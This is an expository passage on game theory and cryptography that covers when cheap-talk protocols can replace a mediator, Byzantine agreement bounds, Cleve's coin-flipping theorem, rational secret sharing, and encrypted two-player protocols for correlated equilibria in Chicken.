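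The result in the third row relies on making false shares easy to recognise. Abraham and colleagues describe a method called *check vectors*. Suppose one player has a share, 4, and a tag, 3, while another has a multiplier, 2, and a check value, 3, with all arithmetic modulo 7. The second player accepts the share because 4 + 3 × 2 is 10, which is 3 modulo 7. To pass off a 5 as its share, the first player would have to change the tag to 6, but the right tag depends on the multiplier, which the first player doesn't know. Each of the six possible multipliers requires a different tag, so the lie succeeds one time in six. A larger modulus can make the chance as small as the players like, but never zero, so this method leaves a small error.

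Once the players can discard false shares, they need only $k+t+1$ true ones, and the honest players hold that many whenever $n > 2k+2t$. The players also need broadcast, so that everyone agrees on which shares to discard. Rabin and Ben-Or published a protocol of this kind in 1989. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether some other method could remove the error.

In the last two rows, "cryptography" means that the players can carry out *oblivious transfer*, a two-party protocol in which the receiver gets one of several values and the sender doesn't learn which. This is possible if no player has unlimited computing power and if certain functions exist that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a key. The deviators may then be a majority of the group, and in the fifth row they may be all but one of the players. A majority can stop the protocol when it suits them, so without a punishment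 strategy the players have to release the results gradually, which takes longer the smaller the error they want.

These two rows have less published proof than the others, because Abraham and colleagues leave the proofs to a manuscript that they list as unpublished. Their theorem for the fourth row assumes a punishment strategy, but they say in the introduction that the players don't need one. The introduction is probably right. They also say that more than $k+3t$ players can essentially set up a PKI themselves, and the fifth row would then apply.

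### Byzantine agreement

Abraham and colleagues also proved that, in general, smaller groups can't get the same results. For most of the thresholds, they built a game in which any cheap-talk implementation would solve a version of *Byzantine agreement* that no protocol can solve.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport introduced Byzantine agreement in 1980. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, describes it with $n$ soldiers, up to $t$ of whom may be traitors. Each soldier initially prefers either to attack or to retreat. The loyal soldiers must all reach the same decision. If there are no traitors and all the soldiers have the same preference, they must follow it, which rules out trivial solutions such as always attacking.

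Loyal soldiers can easily agree on whether to attack if the at most $t$ traitors can only fall silent. Everybody announces a preference, passes on everything they hear for $t$ more rounds, and attacks if they know of anyone who prefers attacking. News that first reaches a soldier in the last round has passed through $t+1$ others, so at least one of them is loyal and has told everyone. The method fails if traitors can lie, because they can tell different soldiers different things.

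Three soldiers can't reach agreement if one of them may be a traitor who lies. Abraham and colleagues prove this with an argument based on one by Fischer, Lynch and Merritt. They imagine many copies of the three soldiers, A, B and C, arranged in a ring that repeats in that order. Each copy follows the protocol and talks only to its two neighbours. The copies in one half of the ring prefer to attack, and those in the other half prefer to retreat.

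Messages travel one place per round, so in a long enough ring, the copies in the middle of the attacking half will finish before they hear from the retreating half. As far as they can tell, they are three loyal soldiers who all want to attack, so they must attack. For the same reason, the copies in the middle of the retreating half must retreat. Somewhere between them, two neighbours must reach different decisions. Those two could also be real soldiers facing a traitor who plays all the other copies, so a traitor can make two loyal soldiers disagree.

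If the soldiers toss coins, the traitor has to guess the outcomes to imitate the other copies. The guess might almost never be right, but the chance isn't zero. Lamport had already proved the result for protocols that use no randomness and have a fixed time limit. Abraham and colleagues extended it to randomized protocols that finish in finite expected time.

### From soldiers to players

Abraham and colleagues used this result to show that the first row's universal protocols need more than $3k+3t$ players. In the smallest case, there are three players, with $k = 1$ and $t = 0$. Each player's type is 0 or 1, at random. The players each choose to be "good" or "bad", and good players also announce 0, 1 or "punish". The payoffs depend on a number $M$:

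- If at least two good players announce the same number, and it is the type of at least one of them, every good player who announced it gets 1 and anyone else gets 0.
- If at least two good players announce "punish", or if all three players are bad, everyone gets −1.
- In all other cases, good players get $-6M$ and bad players get $2M$.

With a mediator, the players report their types, the mediator tells them the majority number, and they all announce it and get 1 each. If one player lies or disobeys, the other two still announce the same number, and it is the type of at least one of them. The deviator therefore can't get more than 1, however large $M$ is.

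If a single cheap-talk protocol with finite expected running time could replace this mediator for every value of $M$, three soldiers could use it to reach agreement, treating their preferences as types and the announcements as decisions. But a traitor among them would have some chance of making the other two disagree. In the game, the same player can send the traitor's messages and choose to be bad. That player gets $2M$ if the others disagree and otherwise loses at most 1. If they disagree once in a thousand runs and $M$ is 2,001, the player's average payoff is more than 3, compared with 1 for following the protocol. So the protocol isn't an equilibrium for every $M$.

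Three players who know $M$ can still replace the mediator. Any two of them can hold the third to a payoff of −1 by both announcing "punish", so the second row of the table applies. The protocol they use must depend on $M$, because no single protocol works for every value.

Without a punishment strategy, knowing the payoffs may not be enough to replace the mediator. Bárány gave an example where three players can't reproduce the mediator's equilibrium exactly. Abraham and colleagues showed that even reproducing it with a small error can be impossible. They used the ordinary version of Byzantine agreement, which is harder than Halpern's because loyal soldiers who share a preference must follow it even if there are traitors. In this version, some traitor can cause a failure at least one time in six. In the matching game, a bad player gets 16 when this happens and never gets less than 0, so cheating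 earns more than 2 on average, compared with 1 for following the protocol.

The bound for the second row uses soldiers who can also decide that they have detected treachery. If there are at most $t$ traitors, the loyal soldiers must agree on whether to attack or retreat. If there are more, they must either all agree on one of these or all detect treachery. In the reduction, a malicious player corresponds to an ordinary traitor, and a rational player to a traitor who is afraid of being detected. With $k = t = 1$, five players can't always implement the mediator, even if they know the payoffs, have a punishment strategy and are allowed a small error.

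### When half the players collude

Five players can replace the mediator if they have a broadcast channel, but broadcast doesn't help against a coalition of half the players. Heller's *Minority-proof cheap-talk protocol* (2005) gives a protocol for correlated equilibria that withstands any coalition of fewer than half the players, and shows that, in general, no cheap-talk protocol can withstand a coalition of half. An earlier version, *A minority-proof cheap-talk protocol*, describes the protocol as universal and says that it uses only private channels between pairs of players.

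Heller's protocol extended a result by Ben-Porath that covered only a single deviator. Heller's threshold is the second row of the table with $t = 0$. Abraham and colleagues prove that a protocol with a fixed number of rounds, like Ben-Porath's, can't work in general. Heller's protocol has no fixed limit, but they say that his 2005 manuscript has similar problems. Their own protocol reaches the same thresholds, so these problems don't change how many players are needed.

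Each half of the players can pool its information and act as one player, so it is enough to show that two players can't replace a mediator. In Chicken, suppose the two players talk and then choose (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C) a third of the time each. Both have seen every message, so if each might still choose either action after some conversation, their private coin tosses would sometimes lead to (D, D), which must never happen. Every conversation must therefore settle at least one player's action. When the outcome is going to be (C, C), that player is certain to play C, and the other can work this out from the messages and gain by playing D instead.

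The idea goes back to work on mental poker by Shamir, Rivest and Adleman. Earlier proofs assumed that the players know when the talking has stopped, but Abraham and colleagues did not need this assumption. With only two players, broadcast does not help because each already hears everything the other says. Cryptography does help, because the messages can determine one player's action in a way that would take the other too long to work out.

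### Why some groups need a PKI

With $t = 0$, the two cryptographic rows of the table are the same, so rational players don't need a PKI even if they collude. They may need one if some players are malicious. With $k = t = 1$, five players can replace the mediator without a PKI, but four can't in general.

Suppose one of four players, the leader, has to send a number, 0 or 1, to the other three, X, Y and Z. X hears a 1 from the leader. Z reports having heard a 1 as well, but Y reports a 0. If Y is the only liar, X has to go with 1, because otherwise a single malicious player could block an honest leader's message. But the leader and Z may be colluding, and may have told X that the number is 1 and Y that it is 0. X can't tell these two cases apart, so X goes with 1 in both. When the leader and Z collude, Y is in the same position, with X as the apparent liar, and goes with 0. The two honest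 players then disagree. Abraham and colleagues built a game in which such a colluding pair profits from the disagreement.

If messages were signed, Y could expose the leader by showing X a signed 0. But X would have to know that the signature was the leader's. Without an agreed record of keys, a lying Y could make up a key, sign a 0 with it and claim that the key belonged to the leader. This takes little computing power, so assuming that the players are computationally limited doesn't help.

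A fifth player makes the deception harder. It will have heard either 0 or 1 from the leader and, if honest, will report the same number to both X and Y. One of them will then hear two players contradict the leader. A single malicious player can't account for that, so whoever hears it can decline to choose either number. Abraham and colleagues note that groups too small to set up a PKI could instead use a trusted preparation phase in which the players can broadcast.

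### Games that need fewer players

The lower bounds show only that some games need this many players. Each proof starts from a strongly robust equilibrium with a mediator and shows that no cheap-talk protocol for it is robust even in the weaker sense. Many other equilibria are easier to reproduce. For example, two players can replace the public coin in Chicken without punishment or cryptography. They simultaneously announce 0 or 1, with silence counting as 0, and use whether the numbers match as the coin flip.

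A weaker definition of resilience can also reduce the number of players needed. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* proposes a definition called semi-strong, under which a protocol designed for one deviator can withstand coalitions of any size if the designer can add actions to the game.

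## Why would self-interested players finish the protocol?

Most of these protocols end with the players sending each other the last shares, which they use to work out their recommendations. If half or more of the players may deviate, a player who learns its recommendation early can *abort*, that is, stop taking part before the others learn theirs.

Dodis and Rabin use Chicken to show why a player might abort. Suppose player 2 learns its recommendation before player 1 does. If it is D, player 2 expects 5 and finishes the protocol. If it is C, player 2 expects only 5/2 from following it, so it stops sending messages, and player 1 must act without a recommendation. If player 1 then plays C with probability 2/3, as often as the mediator would have recommended it, player 2 can play D and expect 2/3 × 5, or 3 1/3. Since player 2 is told to play C two times in three, aborting in those cases raises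 its overall expected payoff from 3 1/3 to almost 3.9.

In Chicken, player 1 can keep player 2 from going silent by threatening to dare in response, but not every game has such a punishment strategy.

Cryptographers call a protocol *fair* if all honest parties learn their outputs whenever anyone does. Dodis and Rabin list protocols that always deliver the outputs if fewer than half the parties are malicious. The ones they list for larger coalitions keep the inputs private and the outputs correct, but are fair only with a physical aid such as sealed envelopes.

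### Cleve's coin-flipping theorem

Two parties who take turns sending messages can't even flip a perfectly fair coin if one of them may cheat. Cleve (1986) proved this in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* and worked out how much bias a cheater can always cause.

A simple coin-flipping protocol shows why a player might quit early. Player 2 picks a bit, 0 or 1, and sends it to player 1 in encrypted form. Player 1 replies with a bit. Player 2 then reveals the key, and the result is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they don't. Player 2 can't change its bit, but it knows the result before player 1 does. If it wants a 0 and sees that the result will be 1, it can refuse to reveal the key. Player 1 then has to pick a random bit to replace the missing one, so the result is 0 three times in four.

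Cleve describes a protocol that repeats this toss $r$ times and takes the majority. If player 2 quits, player 1 replaces the missing bits with random ones, so quitting changes the count by at most one. This changes the majority with a probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{r}$. Using a hundred times as many tosses therefore reduces the bias to about a tenth, but no number of tosses eliminates it.

The theorem covers every protocol of this type. Suppose that it has $r$ rounds and that two honest parties end up with the same bit with probability at least $1/2 + q$. Then one party can push the probability of the other's bit at least

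$$\frac{q}{4r+1}$$

away from 1/2. If honest parties always agree, $q$ is 1/2 and the bound is $1/(8r+2)$, or 1/802 for a hundred rounds.

The proof uses each party's *default bit*, the bit it would output if the other party quit at that moment. Before anyone sends a message, the two default bits are independent, so if they are fair, they agree half the time. (If player 2's default bit isn't fair, player 1 can bias the result by never sending anything.) By the end, honest parties' bits agree always, or at least more than half the time. Some message in between must therefore make agreement noticeably more likely.

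Suppose player 1 is about to send that message and wants a 0. If its own default bit is 0, player 1 sends the message, which makes player 2's default bit more likely to be 0 too, and then quits. If its default bit is 1, player 1 quits without sending, and player 2 has to use its older default bit, which depends less on player 1's. Counting both players, both target bits, every round and the option of never speaking, Cleve lists $4r + 1$ such attacks. Their average bias is at least $q/(4r+1)$, so at least one attack has a bias that large. The attacker only has to follow the protocol and choose when to quit, so encryption can't prevent this.

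Cleve extended the theorem to larger groups by letting each half of the group act as one party. Beimel, Omri and Orlov state in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that if at least half the parties can be malicious, they can cause a bias of order $1/r$. For more than two decades, the best known protocols allowed a bias of order $1/\sqrt{r}$. Cryptographers have since found a two-party protocol that matches Cleve's bound.

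Cleve's theorem doesn't apply to the public coin in Chicken because the two players announce their bits simultaneously, while Cleve's parties take turns. Even with simultaneous messages, self-interested players may prefer to send nothing.

### Keeping a share back

In *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, Halpern and Teague (2004) asked whether self-interested players would reveal their shares of a secret. They assumed that each player wants above all to learn the secret, and then wants as few others as possible to learn it.

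Suppose that any $m$ of the $n$ players' shares are enough to recover the secret, and that all players broadcast their shares at the same moment. A player learns the secret if at least $m-1$ others send their shares, whether or not it sends its own. If exactly $m-1$ others send theirs, sending its own share lets them learn the secret too. So a player never loses by withholding its share, and sometimes gains by keeping the secret from others.

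If the players need all $n$ shares to learn the secret, sending them isn't a Nash equilibrium, because a player who withholds its share while the others send theirs will be the only one to learn it. If they need fewer, it is an equilibrium for everyone to send, because one missing share doesn't stop anyone from learning the secret. Halpern and Teague consider that equilibrium unreasonable because sending is *weakly dominated* by withholding, meaning that withholding never does worse and sometimes does better. They don't expect rational players to use a weakly dominated strategy.

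More rounds of messages don't help if everyone knows which round is the last. In that round, a player can't get anything in return for useful information, so it sends none. The players know this in the round before, so they have no reason to send any then either, and so on back to the beginning. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma breaks down in the same way when both players know how many times they will play.

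To make the informal argument precise, Halpern and Teague delete every weakly dominated strategy, then every strategy that is weakly dominated among those left, and so on. They prove that in a game with a known time limit, no strategy that reveals a share survives. This is harder to prove than the informal argument suggests, because a strategy may look bad only compared with strategies removed in an earlier step. They extend the result to multiparty computation (MPC) of any non-constant function. All the standard MPC protocols they cite have a known time limit.

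Their remedy was to make the players unsure which round would be last. In a first version for three players, each tosses a coin and sends its share only if the coin lands heads. The players then reveal their coins, and if someone has cheated, they all stop for good. With fair coins, a player who withholds its share has only a 1/4 chance of receiving both of the others. But the method fails when exactly two coins land heads, because the player with tails then receives the two shares it needs and has no reason to continue.

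Halpern and Teague therefore have the players first work out whether the number of heads is odd, without revealing the individual coins. A player sends its share only if the number is odd and its own coin landed heads. Either all three players send, or only one does. If each coin lands heads with probability $h$, a player who is supposed to send knows that the others are both sending with probability

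$$\frac{h^2}{h^2 + (1-h)^2}.$$

For $h = 1/4$, a player who withholds has a 1/10 chance of being the only one to learn the secret, so withholding is a bad bet unless the player values that outcome very highly. But the protocol takes an expected $5/h^3$ steps, which is 320 for $h = 1/4$, and the dealer has to issue new shares after every failed attempt.

### Real rounds and dummy rounds

Halpern and Teague also claimed that two players could not share a secret in this way. Gordon and Katz (2006) contradicted this in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* with a two-player protocol. The protocol also works for larger groups, where it is simpler than Halpern and Teague's, and it can run without the dealer's continual involvement. That same year, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern published a similar protocol that also handles coalitions.

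The new idea was to hide whether the shares are worth anything. In Halpern and Teague's protocol, the players always hold shares of the real secret. In the later protocols, as Dodis and Rabin describe them, each round goes as follows:

- The players run an MPC protocol that produces fresh shares. With probability $a$ these are shares of the real secret, and otherwise they are shares of a dummy value that everyone will recognise. Nobody can tell which from its own share.
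- The players all broadcast their shares at the same moment.
- If anyone fails to send a share or sends one that doesn't fit, the others stop for good. If the shares give the dummy value, the players start another round. If they give the secret, the players are done.

The MPC protocol doesn't have to be fair, because a player who aborts after seeing its own output has only a share, which gives no information about the secret.

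Abraham and colleagues use a three-player game to show how small $a$ has to be. Each player has one point on a straight line whose value at zero is the secret, and each must announce 0 or 1. We can treat the secret as a fair bit. If all three announce it, they get 1 each. Otherwise, a player who announces the secret gets 2 and a player who doesn't gets −3. With a mediator, the players report their points. If the points lie on one line, the mediator tells the players the secret. Otherwise, it tells everyone 0.

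Suppose the players drop the mediator and exchange their points all at once. Player 3 can send a false point and still receive two true ones, which are enough to find the secret. The other two see three points that don't lie on a line and can't tell who lied, so they both announce 0. If the secret is 0, everyone is right and player 3 gets 1. If the secret is 1, only player 3 is right and it gets 2. Its average payoff is 1.5, compared with 1 if it is honest, so it will cheat.

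Now add dummy rounds. A player who cheats in a dummy round ends the conversation without having learned anything. Knowing that the others will announce 0, it does best to announce 1, which earns 2 half the time and −3 the other half. The average is −0.5. (Announcing 0 would earn −1 on average.) Since the player can't tell the two kinds of round apart, cheating doesn't pay if

$$1.5a - 0.5(1-a) = 2a - 0.5 \le 1,$$

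which means that $a$ can be at most 3/4. With $a = 3/4$, the players need only 4/3 rounds on average.

The limit on $a$ depends on the payoffs. If being right when somebody else is wrong earned 4 instead of 2, cheating would yield 2.5 in a real round and 0.5 in a dummy round, so $a$ could be at most 1/4 and the players would need at least four rounds on average. If being right when somebody else is wrong earned more than 5, no value of $a$ would work without a harsher punishment, because a player would do better by provoking the others into announcing 0, then betting on 1, than by being honest.

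The protocol also depends on everyone broadcasting simultaneously. Otherwise, whoever speaks last could learn the secret and withhold their own share. In *Games For Exchanging Information*, Kol and Naor study players who can communicate only by broadcast. They show that some of the most desirable properties are impossible to achieve if the players' values come from a bounded range. They also give a scheme with simultaneous broadcast that uses shares from an unbounded range.

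Halpern and Teague believed that rational secret sharing would be impossible if messages could take arbitrarily long to arrive. In *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*, Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache later proposed protocols that don't need simultaneous messages and can run even over networks with such delays.

### Why there can't be a fixed last round

With $a = 3/4$, the chance that the three players need more than ten rounds is about one in a million. They might therefore agree to stop at ten rounds and make the tenth one real. But a player who reaches round ten then knows that it is real, and gains 0.5 by cheating. The chance of getting that far is $(1/4)^9$, or 1 in 262,144, so a plan to cheat only in round ten raises the player's expected payoff by about two millionths, and the protocol is no longer an exact equilibrium.

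Abraham and colleagues proved that every protocol with a fixed limit on the number of rounds has this problem. In general, three players can't implement a mediator's equilibrium within such a limit, even if they know each other's payoffs and have a punishment strategy.

Suppose some protocol for the secret-bit game always finishes within a fixed number of rounds. Then there is a first round by the end of which all three players always know the secret. In some runs, at least one of them, say player 1, doesn't know it before that round. Everything player 1 has seen so far in such a run is consistent with both 0 and 1, so player 1 must learn the bit from that round's messages.

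Suppose player 2 behaves as though its history pointed to 0, while player 3 behaves as though its history pointed to 1. Player 1 can't announce both 0 and 1 with certainty. If it doesn't always announce 0, player 3 can gain by pretending its history points to 1 when the secret is 0 and player 2 is honest. Player 3 still receives the others' messages for that round, so it always learns the secret and gets at least 1, and it gets 2 whenever player 1 is fooled. If player 1 always announces 0, player 2 can gain in the same way by pretending its history points to 0 when the secret is 1. Punishment comes too late, because the cheat has already learned the secret.

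For larger groups, the theorem applies when $n$ is more than $2k+3t$ but at most $3k+3t$. It strengthens Halpern and Teague's result for these groups by showing that a protocol with a fixed limit isn't even a Nash equilibrium, whether or not players avoid weakly dominated strategies. The restriction isn't severe in practice, because these groups have an exact protocol whose expected running time doesn't depend on the payoffs.

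The theorem exposed an error in Ben-Porath's work, because his protocol has a fixed number of rounds. In 2003, he published a proof that three or more players can implement a mediator's sequential equilibrium if they have a punishment strategy. He required the punishment to be an equilibrium that is worse for the players than the one they want to implement.

*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* calls the error serious but says a minor modification, which Ben-Porath published in 2021, repairs the proof for more than three players. With more than three players, no punishment strategy is needed, according to Geffner and Halpern's own theorem. For three players, Abraham and colleagues' unbounded protocol achieves the result Ben-Porath wanted, but only for Nash equilibrium.

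### How long the conversation must last

Two players, or any group in which half the members may deviate, face a stricter limit. Abraham and colleagues proved that the expected length of the conversation must in general depend on the payoffs, even if the players have a punishment strategy and use cryptography and broadcast. Without a punishment strategy, it must also depend on the error the players are willing to accept.

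The proof uses a game in which two players hold shares of a secret number from 0 to 6. If both name it, each gets 1. If only one does, that player gets $M$ and the other gets about $2 - M$. If neither does, each gets 1 or slightly less. A player can't profit by giving a mediator a false share, because the shares carry check vectors that let the mediator catch a lie six times in seven.

At the start, each player can guess the secret correctly with probability 1/7, and at the end both know it. If the conversation takes $b$ rounds on average, it finishes within $2b$ rounds at least half the time. By then, each player's chance of guessing correctly must average at least 4/7. A rise of 3/7 over $2b$ rounds means that in some round the chance rises by an amount of order $1/b$. Cleve's proof uses much the same argument to show that an attacker can gain an advantage, since a necessary change spread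 over a limited number of messages must be sizable at one of them.

Around that jump, one of the players can get ahead. It sends nothing, receives the other's message as usual, and then names its best guess. The other player has to make do with what it knew a round earlier. The quitter's lead is of order $1/b$, and the payoffs determine what this is worth:

- If $M$ is large enough, even a small lead is worth more than the permitted error. However long a conversation the players plan, there is some $M$ for which it is too short.
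- If $M$ is 2 and a player gets exactly 1 when neither names the secret, there is no punishment strategy. The quitter's gain is then about as large as its lead. To keep the gain below epsilon, the conversation must last for a number of rounds proportional to 1/epsilon, so halving the permitted error doubles the shortest possible conversation.

In Abraham and colleagues' protocol for groups without a punishment strategy, if one player knows the mediator's value with probability $p$ at any point, the others know it with probability at least $p$ minus epsilon. The expected running time grows in proportion to 1/epsilon, which the lower bound shows is unavoidable. The bound also shows that two-player protocols published by Urbano and Vila in 2002 and 2004 can't be correct in general, because their running time doesn't depend on the payoffs.

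This dependence on payoffs is awkward because players often don't know what the others stand to gain. Dodis and Rabin list secret-sharing protocols that withstand coalitions of fewer than half the players and take a fixed expected number of rounds, but even these require the players to know one parameter that depends on the payoffs. Asharov and Lindell's *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* shows that two players can't avoid the dependence under the usual assumptions about what they want.

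Incentives can also make fairness easier to achieve. Cleve's theorem allows for a party that wants to bias the result whatever the consequences, but a self-interested player quits only if it expects to gain by quitting. In 2012, Groce and Katz showed that two rational players can compute any function fairly if at least one of them would strictly gain from computing it with a trusted party's help. A few honest players also help. *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2009) gives a simple protocol with which many rational players and a small minority of honest ones will, with high probability, all learn a shared secret. Players can also change the payoffs by putting down deposits that they lose if they quit.

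## How can two players draw correlated recommendations on their own?

Two players who can only talk and have unlimited time to study each other's messages can do no better than they could with a public coin or die. Bárány proved this in the paper that introduced his four-player protocol.

Both players have seen every message, so after any conversation they choose their actions independently, and each must play a best response to the other. They are therefore playing a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game, and talking only lets them choose among such equilibria.

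The expected payoffs are then weighted averages of Nash payoffs. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the Nash payoffs. In Chicken, it is a triangle with corners at (5, 1), (1, 5) and (5/2, 5/2). The highest equal payoff in this triangle is 3 for each player, so the mediator's payoff of 3 1/3 each lies outside it.

### Messages that take too long to read

Bárány's limit holds only if both players can work out everything the messages imply. If the messages are encrypted, a player with unlimited time could still read them by trying every key, but a real player would never finish. Two players can therefore know different things after the same conversation.

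In 2000, Dodis and colleagues used this to replace the mediator in two-player games. They first had to adapt the idea of an equilibrium. A *security parameter* $k$, roughly the length of the keys, sets how hard the encryption is to break. A strategy is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $k$. A pair of efficient strategies $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ is a *computational Nash equilibrium* if, for every efficient alternative $\sigma_1'$,

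$$u_1(\sigma_1', \sigma_2) \le u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) + \text{negl}(k),$$

and the same holds for player 2. The last term is *negligible*, which means that it shrinks faster than $1/k$, $1/k^2$ or any other such fraction as $k$ grows. The definition needs this allowance because a player can always try to guess the key. If the key has 128 bits, a single guess adds less than $10^{-37}$ of a point to a player's expected payoff in Chicken.

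If secure two-party protocols exist for non-trivial functions, then every correlated equilibrium of a two-player game has the same expected payoffs as some computational Nash equilibrium of the game with cheap talk. Cryptography can't achieve payoffs beyond those of correlated equilibria, since a mediator could simulate the players' conversation.

In the proof, the players run an MPC protocol that draws the recommended actions in place of the mediator, and then each plays the action they receive. If one player catches the other cheating or quitting, they punish the other by holding them to their *minmax* payoff, the lowest payoff a player can impose on an opponent who responds as well as possible. In Chicken, the minmax payoff is 1.

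If a player could gain noticeably more by cheating in the protocol than is possible with a trusted party, we could tell from its payoffs which of the two the players were using. A secure protocol makes the two indistinguishable, so it is enough to consider the trusted party. The only new option there is for a player to hear its own recommendation and then stop the other player from getting one. This never helps, because a player who obeys is making its best response to what it expects the other to do, and a best response always earns at least the minmax payoff.

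### Drawing from an encrypted list

General MPC protocols would be enough for the theorem, but Dodis and colleagues also designed a faster one. Both players know a list of pairs and want to pick one pair at random so that each player learns only their own half of it.

The protocol uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the public key but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Each encryption includes a random number, so two encryptions of the same message look unrelated. Anyone can also *re-randomise* an encryption, turning it into a new encryption of the same message, without being able to read the message.

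ElGamal's scheme has these properties. The following small example uses arithmetic modulo 23. Player 1's secret key is 3, and the public key is $2^3 = 8$. To encrypt a number $m$, you pick a random $r$ and compute the pair $(2^r, m \times 8^r)$. If 2 stands for C and $r$ is 1, the encryption is (2, 16). To re-randomise it, you pick another random number $s$ and multiply the two parts by $2^s$ and $8^s$. If $s$ is 3, these are 8 and 6, so (2, 16) becomes (16, 4). To decrypt this, player 1 cubes the first part, which gives 2, and divides the second part by that to get 2, which stands for C. Anybody can find the secret key when the numbers are this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when they are hundreds of digits long.

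For Chicken, the list is (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C), and a run of the protocol could go like this:

1. Player 1 puts the pairs in a random order, say (D, C), (C, D), (C, C). It encrypts the six halves separately and sends them to player 2 as three rows.
2. Player 2 picks a row at random, say the third. It re-randomises the encryption of player 1's half and sends it back.
3. Player 1 decrypts this and finds a C. It can't match the new encryption to any that it sent, so as far as it knows, player 2 picked either the second row or the third.
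4. Player 1 reveals player 2's half of every row (C, D, C) and the random numbers it used to encrypt them. Player 2 checks these against the encryptions from step 1 and looks up its own row, which has a C. The first row also has a C, so player 2 can't tell whether player 1 got D or C.

This resembles Bárány's scrambled list, except that encryption replaces the two helpers. In both methods, the draw is fair if at least one player chooses at random.

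Both players could still cheat. In step 1, player 1 could replace (C, C) with a second copy of (D, C). The halves player 1 reveals in step 4 would still be two Cs and a D, so player 2 wouldn't notice, and player 1's expected payoff would rise to 3 2/3. In step 2, player 2 could ignore the rows, send back its own encryption of a C, and then dare.

Each player must therefore give a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. After step 1, player 1 proves that its rows are a reordering of the agreed list, but doesn't reveal the order. After step 2, player 2 proves that it sent back a re-randomised copy of player 1's half of some row, but doesn't reveal which. Player 1 also proves at the start that its key is sound, so that it can't later claim an encryption meant something else. Step 4 needs no such proof because player 2 can check the random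 numbers.

Player 1 can prove the first of these by shuffling and re-randomising its rows again to make a second list. Player 2 then tosses a coin to decide whether player 1 must show how the second list matches the rows or how it matches the agreed list. Either answer alone reveals nothing about the order of the rows. But if the rows aren't a reordering of the agreed list, the second list can't match both, so player 2 has at least an even chance of catching the lie. After twenty repetitions, a liar has less than one chance in a million of going undetected.

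Dodis and colleagues fit the protocol, including its proofs, into five messages. For a list of $n$ pairs, the players do about $1.5nk$ re-randomisations.

### If a player stops early

Player 1 learns its recommendation first, in step 3, and could stop before step 4 if it finds a C. The threat that player 2 will then dare deters it from stopping. Player 2 cannot do the same, because the conversation is over by the time it learns its recommendation. In other games, carrying out the punishment may also hurt the punisher, so the threat may not be credible.

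Five messages are enough in Chicken, even though some two-player games need a conversation whose length depends on the payoffs. In the game about naming a secret number, a player who quits early has learned a secret that is still valuable, and no punishment can undo that. In Chicken, a player who quits early has learned only a recommendation, which helps predict the other player's action only while the other player follows the plan.

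### Unequal probabilities

The protocol picks each entry on the list with equal probability. To make one pair more likely than another, the players can list it several times, but the list may become very long. For example, a pair with probability one in a million requires a list of a million entries.

Teague's *Selecting Correlated Random Actions* (2004) improved on this, but the work required can still grow exponentially with the number of digits in the probabilities. A cheater also has some chance of escaping detection. The players can reduce this chance by doing more work, and higher payoffs require more work to make cheating unprofitable.

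*Efficient Correlated Action Selection* (Atallah, Blanton and colleagues, 2007) avoids the copies by giving each pair a range of numbers. If three pairs have probabilities 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2, the first gets the number 0, the second gets 1 to 3, and the third gets 4 to 7. The players jointly draw a number from 0 to 7 that neither knows. They find the range it falls in by repeatedly halving the list and securely comparing the number with the boundary. Both players shuffle the encrypted list beforehand, so the position where the search ends reveals nothing about which pair they drew.

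That version of their protocol assumes that players follow instructions but try to learn more than they should. If players may also cheat, the work is proportional to the number of pairs times the number of binary digits in the probabilities. For three pairs and twenty digits, this product is 60, whereas the older protocols may need about a million steps. By their comparison, general-purpose MPC takes the same order of work when players may cheat, so their protocol's main advantage is over Teague's. For equal probabilities, they recommend the protocol from 2000.

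Urbano and Vila also tried to replace the mediator in two-player games by relying on limits to computation. *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* (Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, 2013) reports that *Problems With Coordination in Two-Player Games* (Teague, 2008) showed this approach to be flawed. Some economists still cite it without mentioning the flaw. For instance, *Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) credits Urbano and Vila, as well as Dodis and colleagues, with the two-player result.

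### What has to be hard to compute

Hubáček and colleagues worked out which cryptographic assumptions two players need if they take turns sending messages. The answer depends on the payoffs they want:

- The players can reach the payoffs of a single Nash equilibrium without talking.
- They can reach all the payoffs that require a mixture of Nash equilibria if and only if *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.
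- They can reach all the correlated-equilibrium payoffs outside those mixtures if and only if a protocol for oblivious transfer exists. Cryptographers consider this a stronger assumption.

The second case includes tossing a coin to decide who dares in Chicken. The players can use the simple protocol with an encrypted bit that Cleve describes, because a one-way function is enough to build the encryption it needs. They add the rule that if one player quits, the other dares. Cleve's theorem still applies, so a player can bias the toss by quitting, but only against itself. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) uses the same kind of threat for mixtures in general. If a player quits, the outcome is the Nash equilibrium that is worst for that player.

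Hubáček and colleagues show that one-way functions are also necessary, using a game similar to Chicken in which one player gets 4 and the other 0 if exactly one of them dares. If the players can reach an average payoff of 2 each by talking, their conversation works as a coin toss that neither can bias in their own favour. Impagliazzo and Luby proved in 1989 that such a toss requires one-way functions.

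The argument about oblivious transfer uses a version of Chicken in which each player gets 15 if both chicken out (C) and 0 if both dare (D). If only one dares, that player gets 21 and the other gets 6. Suppose two players can reach an average payoff of 14 each by talking. The only correlated equilibrium with these payoffs draws (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C) with probability 1/3 each. The messages also can't give a player whose recommendation is C any usable hint about the other's recommendation, because the player would use it to decide when to dare.

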